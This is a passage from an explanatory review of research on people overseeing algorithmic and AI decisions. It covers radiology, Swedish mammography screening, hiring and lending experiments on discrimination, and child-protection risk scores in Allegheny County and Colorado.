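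Teams also did better on both comparisons when people and the AI handled different parts of a task. Gains over people alone were larger when the AI explained its output, unlike in the 2024 review. This may be because a language model's explanation can contain facts the person did not know, whereas many older explanations only showed which inputs had influenced a score. However, the analysis examined each feature separately and did not correct for the number of comparisons, and experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore treat these findings as ideas for new experiments.

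The effect of newer systems is hard to isolate. In the 2024 review, results varied with the year of publication, and the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall loss or gain. This may have been the start of an improvement, though the later analysis shows no sign that it continued. Many of the experiments in that analysis probably used models well behind the current ones, because peer review takes time.

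If an agent wrongly rejects a paper, the search does not follow that paper's citations either. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a model from another company do the same. Its judgments matched 90% of the decisions based on titles and abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers. It found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes extracted from the 30 papers it checked. These checks are reassuring about the extracted numbers, but the samples are too small to show how many eligible papers the agents missed.

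The entry rules also exclude simple predictive models, such as the benefits office's scoring system, so the 2024 review is the closer comparison for an office that uses a conventional risk score. The newer figures are more relevant if reviewers ask a language model to assess the file.

### Radiologists who discounted good predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail how advice can fail. In its experiment, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. In some rounds they saw only the X-ray. In others they also received an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had.

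The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their average accuracy did not improve. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how the radiologists combined the evidence. In simplified form, it is

$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \times \log(\text{weight of AI's evidence}) + d \times \log(\text{own odds})$$

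The weight of the AI's evidence is the factor by which its prediction would change the odds of disease if it were the only evidence. A person who gave full weight to both sources would have $b = d = 1$. For the radiologists, $b$ was estimated at 0.26 and $d$ at 0.88. A prediction strong enough to multiply the odds by ten therefore multiplied the radiologists' odds by only about 1.8. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

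Giving good advice too little weight wastes some of its value, but does not explain why the predictions sometimes made the radiologists less accurate. That happened because of the double counting described in the previous section. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgment, although both were based on the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and the AI estimates a 30% chance for one patient because of a faint shadow. On its own, that estimate is a reason for more suspicion. But a radiologist who has already seen the shadow and thinks the condition likely may have reason to become less suspicious, because the AI estimated only a 30% chance from the same shadow.

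In 22.5% of the assessments analysed, treating the AI's prediction as independent pointed radiologists in the wrong direction, and seeing the prediction made them less accurate. Seeing it made them clearly more accurate in another 25% and slightly less accurate in the rest, so the gains and losses almost cancelled out. Predictions helped most when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. They reduced accuracy when the AI was unsure, which is when an office would most want a reviewer to step in.

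Agarwal and colleagues used these results to calculate the best way to divide the cases. For one group of lung conditions, radiologists should handle up to about half of the cases if missing a diagnosis is harmful enough, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI should decide the rest alone. Nobody tested this division on working radiologists, who might read differently if they knew that the AI had already removed the easy cases. Training might also teach them to use the predictions better, and then more cases should go to a radiologist and the AI together.

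Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so this experiment used the combined opinion of five experienced specialists as the right answer. The specialists had also read the clinical history, so some of the benefit of the history may reflect the radiologists and the specialists working from the same information.

### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme to either standard or AI-supported screening. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram.

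In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, the AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each level. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scans that scored 8 or more, they could also see marks on suspicious areas, but only after reading the scan without them. For the riskiest 1% of scans, they had instructions to call the woman back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

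MASAI therefore combined a sorting arrangement with an advice arrangement. A radiologist still read every scan, whereas in systems like Norway's, caseworkers never see the applications that the system approves.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the final results after two years of follow-up. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

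| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using the new procedure found 29% more cancers than pairs of unaided radiologists, with 44% fewer readings and nearly the same number of false alarms. This is strong evidence that the new procedure was better at finding cancer during screening.

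The evidence on missed cancers is weaker. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases", citing the 12% drop in interval cancers. But the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so chance could explain the drop. The trial's main aim was to show that the AI procedure did not produce over 20% more interval cancers, and it succeeded.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, in which case the women benefited from earlier treatment. Others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which makes this less likely for most of the additional cancers, but two years of follow-up is too short to be certain.

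MASAI does not show complementarity, because it had no group in which the AI decided alone. That comparison could matter, because another Swedish study, led by Karin Dembrower, found AI alone on a par with two radiologists, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. MASAI also cannot separate the effect of the sorting from that of the scores and marks. All the readings took place at one unit in Malmö. The trial did not record race or ethnicity, so it cannot show whether ethnic groups benefited equally.

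The savings depended on the standard procedure having two readers. A benefits office that already assigns one reviewer to each file would save nothing by copying MASAI. It would have to pay a second reviewer to check the riskiest tenth of its applications, but might catch more mistakes.

### Facts that participants could not look up

MASAI is unusual in following real decisions for years. Most of the pooled experiments used short tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish what happens to people's skills over time. One field study suggests that routine use of AI may weaken those skills. After endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, began using AI routinely, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4%. Margondai and colleagues describe this result as contested, partly because the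 study followed only nineteen endoscopists and the patients examined before the change differed from those examined after it.

Average scores can also obscure the most serious mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who lowers average accuracy may still be worth keeping if they prevent rare but very serious errors.

The most serious limitation for the benefits office is that researchers usually give people and the system a fixed set of cases, so participants have only the information on the screen. They could not telephone the woman who was in hospital, for example. The negative averages are therefore good evidence against having a reviewer reconsider the data that the system has already used, but they are much weaker evidence about a reviewer who can find out something new.

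The radiology experiment came closer to that situation when radiologists received the clinical history, which contained facts the AI lacked. The history improved their assessments, but they didn't have to decide which facts were missing or whom to ask.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) offers further evidence that such facts matter. It reanalyses an earlier experiment in which people who consulted a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. People and the model may have done better together largely because people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. This advantage shrinks as models learn more of what people know, although a model could not learn from general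 knowledge that a particular applicant had been in hospital.

Being able to look for new facts is not always enough, either. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants read answers from a language model that they knew was usually but not always right, and could check its claims online. Afterwards they were more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Similarly, a benefits reviewer who sees a high risk score before telephoning an applicant might end the call more convinced by the score, whatever the applicant says.

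## Controlled experiments on discrimination

A score can affect both how many mistakes a reviewer makes and whom they fall on. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) describes an early example. Participants recruited online read short profiles of criminal defendants that included their race, then estimated how likely each defendant was to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Some participants also saw a risk score. They still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and seeing the score led them to give higher estimates for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants.

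This can happen even if the score treats both groups alike. Suppose a participant estimates a 30% risk for each of two defendants, one Black and one white, and the score is 40% for both. If he raises his estimate to 38% for the Black defendant but only to 32% for the white one, he has created a 6-point gap that was in neither the scores nor his first estimates.

Scores can also change how heavily people weigh risk against other aims. Green and Chen tested this with 2,140 members of the public in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021). In simulated pretrial decisions, this shift in weighting increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In simulated government loan decisions, it made participants more cautious and reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%.

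### Fair and discriminatory advice for professionals

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The experiment tested whether these professionals would correct advice from a discriminatory system, and whether they would make advice from a fair one less fair.

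The researchers first needed applicants whose performance they knew. In February 2023, 528 members of the public in the two countries added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, completing 61 on average. They also decided how much they would repay if a lender gave them 100 points that grew to 300. They could return any amount from 0 to 300, and chose 108 on average. Good hires were therefore people who did many sums, and good borrowers those who repaid a lot.

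The researchers used these data to train two systems for hiring and two for lending. Each was a random forest, a program that combines many simple decision trees, and predicted whether an applicant would be among the top 30%. The fair systems used age, education, income and a score from an interview questionnaire. The discriminatory systems, also called "generic", used gender and nationality as well, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers first tried to make the fair systems by reweighting the training data, but could not protect gender and nationality at the same time, so they removed both fields.

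Each professional then chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs. A control group of 460 had no advice, 474 saw the fair system's grades and 477 saw the discriminatory system's. Each applicant had a grade from double minus to double plus for each characteristic that counted, and one overall. Each professional's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. Those with advice knew which kind of system they had, because the instructions warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

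To measure discrimination, Gaudeul and colleagues estimated how each difference between two applicants affected the choice:

$$P(\text{choose applicant 1}) = \beta_0 + \beta_W\,\Delta W + \beta_I\,\Delta I + \dots$$

$\Delta W$ is 1 if applicant 1 is a woman and applicant 2 is a man, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 if they have the same gender. $\Delta I$ is defined the same way for Italians and Germans, and the dots stand for differences in age, education, income and interview score. If $\beta_W$ were zero, gender would make no difference, and if it were 0.05, a woman would win against an otherwise identical man about 55% of the time.

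This measure misses indirect effects. If a system recommended fewer women because they earned less, the formula would attribute the gap to income and not count it as gender discrimination.

### How often the professionals followed the advice

Even when the advice was strongest, the professionals followed it only 55% of the time. The researchers had predicted that they would follow the fair system more often than the discriminatory one, but they did not. Afterwards, they rated the two systems as equally fair. Their self-reported reliance on the system was not significantly related to how often they had followed it.

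EU Policy Lab's earlier project page, *Fair decision-making* (2024), reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The final report found that the advice influenced them, even after allowing for the applicants' characteristics. These accounts are compatible, because an overseer who ignored the system would still agree with it in about half the pairs. Following it in one pair out of ten and ignoring it in the other nine would therefore produce 55% agreement.

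Even that much influence can matter for discrimination, because a biased system consistently favours the same group. Suppose a system always recommends the German over the Italian, and a reviewer follows it in one pair out of ten and tosses a coin for the rest. He will pick the German in 55% of pairs and the Italian in 45%.

Neither system made the professionals more accurate. The figures below are averages for the applicants they chose and for those the system recommended.

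| | Lending: points repaid | Hiring: correct sums |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen without advice | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Chosen with fair advice | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Recommended by the fair system | 114.9 | 61.2 |
| Chosen with discriminatory advice | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Recommended by the discriminatory system | 119.8 | 64.8 |

The unaided choices were no better than picking at random. Always following the system would have paid better, and following the discriminatory system would have paid best. That advantage is probably exaggerated, because the professionals judged the same 528 people whose data the researchers had used to train the systems. With two more fields, the discriminatory system could fit the quirks of this small group more closely without predicting better for new applicants.

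A conference paper on the same experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a system's advice, rather than automation bias. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study also gave good predictions too little weight.

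### Whose bias prevailed

Without advice, the professionals overall favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. Fair advice removed the average disadvantage for men. Advice from the discriminatory system, which favoured men, also shifted choices towards men. The report's summary describes this result as a bias against women, but its detailed results section describes only a smaller disadvantage for men overall and a reversal of it among male professionals.

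The system's bias thus partly offset the professionals' own bias, but only because the two ran in opposite directions. For nationality they ran in the same direction, and professionals who saw the discriminatory grades became less likely to choose Italians. This included Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians on their own. Fair advice did not change the German professionals' bias against Italians.

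The averages also hide differences between individuals. Before seeing any applicants, the professionals stated which kinds they preferred. Slightly more than half preferred men, and 60% preferred Germans, though people in each country tended to prefer their own nationality. The more strongly someone preferred Italians or women, the more often they chose them, with or without advice. A fair system could therefore balance the averages for men and women while individual reviewers still favoured one or the other.

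Gaudeul and colleagues also tested a theory, proposed by the economist T. A. Khan, that fair advice can increase discrimination. For example, an employer might hire a man unless the woman is better by at least 2 points. If the woman's true quality is 7 and the man's is 6, a perfectly accurate and fair system reports those figures, and the man gets the job. Without the system, the employer might misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. Accurate scores remove the errors that sometimes work in her favour. The researchers found no consistent sign of this effect, since the professionals' preferences affected their choices about equally with and without a system.

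### What the professionals said about their employers

Thirteen of the professionals later gave interviews. They distinguished between their own biases, their organisation's and society's, but saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When fairness and the company's interests conflicted, they put the company first. They were volunteers, so their views may not be typical. But if such attitudes are common, staff who are rewarded only for picking applicants who perform well have little reason to overrule a discriminatory system that seems to predict performance better.

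The professionals also believed they judged applicants better case by case than a system could, especially on "soft" qualities. The experiment could not test this properly, because they saw only the characteristics available to the discriminatory system and could not interview anyone. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

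Gaudeul and colleagues recommend moving from reliance on individual overseers to a system of oversight. Employers would tell reviewers when to override, let them record their reasons, review the overrides for bias, and monitor outcomes after the reviewers had acted. These proposals are reasonable given the results, but the experiment did not compare them with the usual arrangement.

### Shortlists with racially biased recommendations

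Advice had a much stronger effect in an American experiment. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked members of the public to choose candidates for 16 occupations, half high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half low-status, such as housekeeper. They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people.

In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The researchers had checked that these four were similarly qualified. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified and was included to test attention and disguise the study's purpose. Candidates' names and their memberships in student and ethnic associations indicated race. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick both candidates from one racial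 group and one from the other.

The researchers supplied the recommendations and controlled how biased these were. They based the moderate bias on tests of three language models that rank résumés, and also reversed that bias to favour the other group. In the severe versions, the system recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

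| Recommendations | How often they favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately pro-White | 74% | 75% |
| Severely pro-White | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

The 90% is the share of shortlists with a White majority, not the share of places that went to White candidates. Without advice, each qualified candidate had about a 75% chance of an interview. With severely pro-White advice, a White candidate's chance rose to about 95%, and a Black, Asian or Hispanic candidate's chance fell to about 55%.

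Participants always did the round without advice first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the later rounds. But the results with neutral advice, which also came later, were almost the same as those without advice, so the order is unlikely to explain such large shifts.

Several differences between the two experiments could explain why one group followed advice so closely and the other hardly did. The European professionals had stated their own preferences, could earn money by choosing well, and compared people who differed in age, education or income. The American participants had little time and four candidates of similar quality. If nothing in the files separates two people, a reviewer appears to lose nothing by accepting a recommendation. Discrimination can do much of its harm in such close cases, because a small influence is enough to change the result. Neither experiment varied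 how similar the candidates were, so this explanation is a conjecture.

Even participants who called the recommendations poor were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the system severely favoured the other group. Those who said the advice was unimportant hardly changed their choices when it matched the familiar stereotype of White candidates in high-status jobs and others in low-status ones. When it reversed the stereotype, their choices changed by 49.3% on average, perhaps because they recognised only the familiar bias.

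### What one file can show

Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a commentary on the experiment, concludes that people cannot adequately identify and correct AI biases that pass into their own decisions. The participants rated the advice only for quality and importance, so their answers do not directly show how many noticed the bias. But even an attentive reviewer could miss it, for a statistical reason.

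Suppose a reviewer thinks his system is equally likely to be neutral or to favour White candidates 74% of the time. He sees it recommend a White candidate over an equally qualified Black one. A neutral system would do that half the time, so this case raises the probability of bias only from 50% to 60%. He would need about 18 such comparisons before a 74% rate would be two standard errors from an even split. Each participant saw recommendations in only three rounds, and the degree of bias changed between rounds.

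Real biases may be much smaller. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models on paired applications with White-coded and Black-coded names. For the oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, the rate of yes answers was 2.12 percentage points higher for White-coded names. The published counts imply roughly 24,000 pairs. The name changed the answer in about 1,400 of them, with the yes going to the White-coded name in 953 and the Black-coded name in 443. A reviewer sees each application once, under one name, so he cannot tell whether another name would have changed the answer. Even if he could, nearly a third of the changed answers would have suggested a bias in the opposite direction.

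The direction of bias can also change as models improve. None of the models released from July 2024 onward showed a significant gap in favour of White names, and some showed one in favour of Black names. Wilson and colleagues' versions with reversed bias therefore resemble some real models. A reviewer who has learned to watch for discrimination against Black applicants might not notice a system that favours them.

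Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, in which 260 people received recommendations biased towards German or Turkish candidates. Those who noticed the bias relied on the recommendations less. The Joint Research Centre told the professionals in its experiment about the bias in advance, and showed them which gender and nationality the system favoured and how much weight it gave to each. They still followed the discriminatory system as often as others followed the fair one.

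That description gave them the system's general pattern but not the results of their own decisions. A professional could know that the system favoured Germans without knowing that he had chosen Germans in eight of his last twelve pairs. Even if he knew, twelve pairs would be too few to rule out chance.

### Tests of remedies

The Joint Research Centre removed gender and nationality from the system. This reduced the disparity between men and women but not between Germans and Italians, and it did not make the choices more accurate. Employers can make this change without retraining anyone, but it doesn't change the reviewers' own preferences.

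The effect of the warning is harder to judge because everyone who used the discriminatory system received one. The professionals might have followed the system even more closely without it. But the warning did not make them trust the discriminatory system less than the fair one, in either their choices or their ratings.

Reviewers could also judge each case before seeing the score, so that it cannot shape their first impression. Green and Chen tested this in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Human Decision Making* (2019), with predictions about defendants and borrowers. Other participants saw explanations of the score, or learned the true outcome after each prediction. Some of these changes improved accuracy, but with all of them, participants still used the scores in a biased way, could not tell how accurate they or the scores were, and did not rely more on the scores when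 the scores were more accurate. The feedback covered one person at a time, so it did not show participants how their errors differed between groups.

Wilson and colleagues tried a remedy that many employers already use in bias training, the implicit association test. People sort words or pictures into categories as quickly as they can, and their reaction times indicate which ideas they associate, in this case race and social status. In half the conditions, participants took the test before choosing candidates, and in the other half they took it afterwards. Taking it first made choices that went against the stereotype, such as choosing Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs, up to 13% more likely.

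The evidence for this effect is weak. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the comparisons between specific groups was. The test shifted choices away from the stereotype in general, and did not clearly make people less responsive to the advice. This shift would reduce the disparity if a system favoured White candidates for high-status jobs, but could widen it if the system already favoured Black candidates. The experiment could not measure accuracy, because the candidates were equally qualified by design.

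In *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the University of Washington's announcement of the results, co-author Aylin Caliskan said she did not want to place all the responsibility on the people who use AI. She argued that the scientists who build the systems know the risks and must work to reduce the bias. The results support her argument, since participants given neutral recommendations treated the groups about equally without any training.

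Neither the European nor the American experiment trained reviewers on cases where the system was known to be wrong, and neither gave them running totals of their decisions by group. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, which is similar to providing such totals. As with the gap in the benefits office, one reviewer would often make too few decisions to reveal a small bias. If the office pooled several reviewers' decisions, opposite preferences could cancel out in the total.

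## Records from child protection and criminal courts

Most people in the experiments judged invented or past cases, and their mistakes harmed nobody. Caseworkers and judges have years of experience with such decisions and can often find facts that a score leaves out, and their decisions affect real families and defendants. Records of their work show whether they use scores better than the people in the experiments did. These records are harder to interpret, though, because researchers usually do not know which decisions were right.

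### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Since August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a risk score to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. State law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse. For other reports, mainly of neglect, a call screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor reviews the recommendation. These other reports made up 85% of the sample in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026).

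A screener knows what the caller alleged and can look up everyone in the household in a county database that covers earlier child welfare cases, arrests and contact with other public services. Before 2016, the county gave screeners little guidance on using these records and could not tell whether a screener had opened them. Screeners almost never found out what later happened to the families, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

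The tool converts the database records into a score from 1 to 20, which reflects the estimated risk that a court will order a child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. The original version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. Race is not an input. The screener normally sees only the highest score in the household and can still decide either way.

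For very high and very low scores, the tool shows a recommendation instead of a number. If the score is above 17 and the family has a child aged 16 or under, the default is to investigate, and only a supervisor can override it. In 2018 the county added a low-risk notice that recommends not investigating, which a screener can override without approval. Investigators never see the score. The tool is advisory, with a strong default for the highest scores.

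The county has revised the model several times, and Rittenhouse and colleagues treat the third version, in use since July 2019, as the current one. They also report that Oregon stopped using a child welfare algorithm and California abandoned plans for one after concerns about racial equity.

### Screeners who saw wrong scores

For a time after the launch, a technical fault put wrong scores on some screens. Database queries returned zeros instead of counts, so part of a family's history could drop out of the calculation. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to test whether screeners followed wrong scores. They recalculated the scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen. Most of the errors were small, but some changed whether the screener saw the notice that made investigation the default.

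Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. If screeners had relied only on the displayed score, they would have investigated families with the same score at the same rate. Families who should have triggered the highest-risk notice were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score appeared, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

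The investigators' findings support the screeners' judgment. Among investigated families in the same 11 to 15 range, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Screeners were less successful with false alarms. They investigated 66% of all cases that showed the highest-risk notice and 57% of those where the notice was a mistake, compared with an overall rate of about 45%. Some families with mistaken notices may have had high correct scores anyway, and the need for a supervisor's approval probably discouraged overrides.

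This is good evidence against the view that people cannot correct a faulty algorithm in practice. However, screeners were well placed to catch this kind of fault, because the correct records were still in the database and they had learned their job by reading them. They may have formed their own view of the family without ever suspecting that a score was wrong. The study does not show that they could improve on a correctly calculated score. De-Arteaga and colleagues also ask whether screeners who have never worked without the tool would do as well.

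### Two baselines for the racial gap

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues estimated that if the Allegheny score had decided alone, the investigation rate for Black children would have been 20 percentage points higher than for white children. When screeners decided using the score, the gap was 9 points. The county then sent the researchers a corrected dataset, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022). The table shows the share of children investigated in the corrected data, counting only reports on which screeners had a choice.

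| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The screeners produced a smaller disparity between the two groups than the score alone would have. The hypothetical rule would investigate every child the tool rates as high-risk, or 58% of all children, which is more than the screeners investigated. A higher overall rate can widen a gap measured in percentage points, but the ratio between the two groups' rates was also smaller with the screeners, at 1.16 instead of 1.36.

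The corrected data reversed another result. In the original analysis, the score alone was more accurate (51.0%) than screeners using it (46.5%). After the correction, the screeners were more accurate (50.4%) than the score alone (48.4%). The reversal came from mundane changes, such as a better way of recognising the same child in several records. Stapleton and colleagues now decline to say which is more accurate. They also doubt that accuracy on the tool's own targets is a fair test, because the screeners were not trying to predict those outcomes.

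Rittenhouse and colleagues compared screeners using the tool with unaided screeners across 79,725 reports made between 2010 and 2019. Before the tool, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to have a report investigated if it involved a Black child. This gap shrank by 3.3 points after the tool was introduced. Among reports with the same score and similar characteristics, a gap of 6.4 points shrank by 3.1. The largest change was in reports with scores of 18 to 20, where a gap of about 9 points shrank by 6. For most of these reports the default is to investigate, which probably explains much of the change.

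The two findings are compatible, because screeners with the tool can have a smaller racial gap than both the score alone and unaided screeners. Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison with the score alone purely theoretical, since the county never meant the tool to work without people. A county deciding whether to remove its screeners would still need that comparison, while one deciding whether to buy a score needs the comparison with unaided screeners.

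The difference between the screeners and the score alone is better supported than the improvement over unaided screeners. The difference is large and remained after the data were corrected. The improvement is 3.3 points in one study but only 0.7 in the table, which covers a shorter period and counts children instead of reports. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in disparities. Even in Rittenhouse and colleagues' figures, the overall gap fell sharply when the tool was introduced and then widened again, although the reduction among the highest-risk reports appears to have lasted.

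A smaller gap could still be harmful if screeners achieved it by overlooking children in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore counted reports that the county did not investigate but where a child entered foster care within six months. Such cases fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of reports involving white children, and from 3.02% to 2.70% of those involving Black children. The larger relative fall for white children suggests that the tool led screeners to investigate some high-risk white families they would previously have passed over. The gap in removals from home within three months also shrank by about half. This result was significant at the 1% level in a simple comparison of the years before and after the tool, but only at the 10% level when Rittenhouse and colleagues added a control group of abuse reports, which the county had to investigate whatever the score.

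Foster care is an imperfect measure of harm, because the decision to remove a child can be mistaken or biased. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that the county hired them to build the tool and that they still work with the county on other projects.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Other changes in a county can affect a comparison of the years before and after it introduces a tool. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, avoided this problem with a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. Between November 2020 and March 2022, child protection teams could see risk scores only for a randomly selected group of families. Families reported again stayed in their original group. The trial covered 4,681 children.

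Each team had about five members, who discussed a report until they agreed on whether to investigate. The score again ran from 1 to 20 and predicted the child's removal from home within two years. It used family history and left out the current allegation, which the team had just heard. Teams did not have to look at the score and had no default to follow. Their notes show that they looked at it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

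Grimon and Mills measured harm using statewide hospital records. They built a single index from six kinds of visit that researchers associate with maltreatment, including injuries, avoidable emergency visits and exposure to drugs. The p-values in the table give the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tool had no effect.

| Outcome | Change when teams could see the score | Evidence |
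|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0.05 standard deviations lower | p = 0.046 |
| Hospital admissions for injury | 21% lower | p = 0.068 |
| Children among the worst 1% on the index | 60% fewer | p = 0.004, but not planned in advance |
| Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income | 50% to 80% smaller | Chance could explain it |
| Share of children investigated | No detectable change | |

Grimon and Mills chose the six kinds of visit before the trial, but not how to combine them. The main result was similar with most alternative methods. It is only just statistically significant, so it is reasonable evidence that the tool protected some children, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

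The results on disparities are less certain. An earlier version of the paper reported the smaller gaps in harm as highly significant, but the authors later traced this to an error in their use of statistical software. Among children with below-average risk scores, teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children, while teams with the score investigated both at similar rates. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23.

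Teams with the score investigated no more high-scoring children than before, but they chose better among children with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they saw when teams had the score, compared with 6% when teams did not. Children whom teams with the score decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards, although this difference was significant only at the 10% level.

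Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams from piecing together a family's history, leaving them more attention for what had changed. With the score available, notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to contain words such as "new" or "prior". The benefits came almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least fifteen minutes. This explanation fits the results, though word counts are only indirect evidence of how people think.

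Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the algorithm did better together than either would have alone. The trial directly supports only the comparison with people alone, because it compared teams with and without the score. It had no group in which the score alone determined whom to investigate, since state law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the family's history. Grimon and Mills simulated such a group by supposing that the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even with assumptions that favoured this rule, the real teams did slightly better across all realistic estimates of how much an investigation helps, but the difference could have been due to chance. The simulated rule would also have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than unaided teams did.

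After the trial, the county made the score available for every family. Other agencies have also adopted the tool. Vaithianathan, who helped build the Allegheny tool, also led the development of this one. She and Putnam-Hornstein lead the research programme that includes the trial.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Hospital records were valuable in Colorado because they cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. Most studies of real decisions lack such a source. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody finds out whether he would have come to court. If a screener closes a report, maltreatment in that family may never be discovered. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases have a known outcome.

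Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court or are arrested again, a rate of 17.5%. An algorithm would also have released 80, including 70 of the same people. Of those 70, 10 missed court or were arrested again. The judge detained the other 10, so we don't know what they would have done if released, and they could have added 0 to 10 cases. The algorithm's rate would therefore be between 12.5% and 25%, and we cannot tell from the records whether it would have done better than the judge.

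This uncertainty can make a study inconclusive. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. When they allowed for every possible outcome among detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

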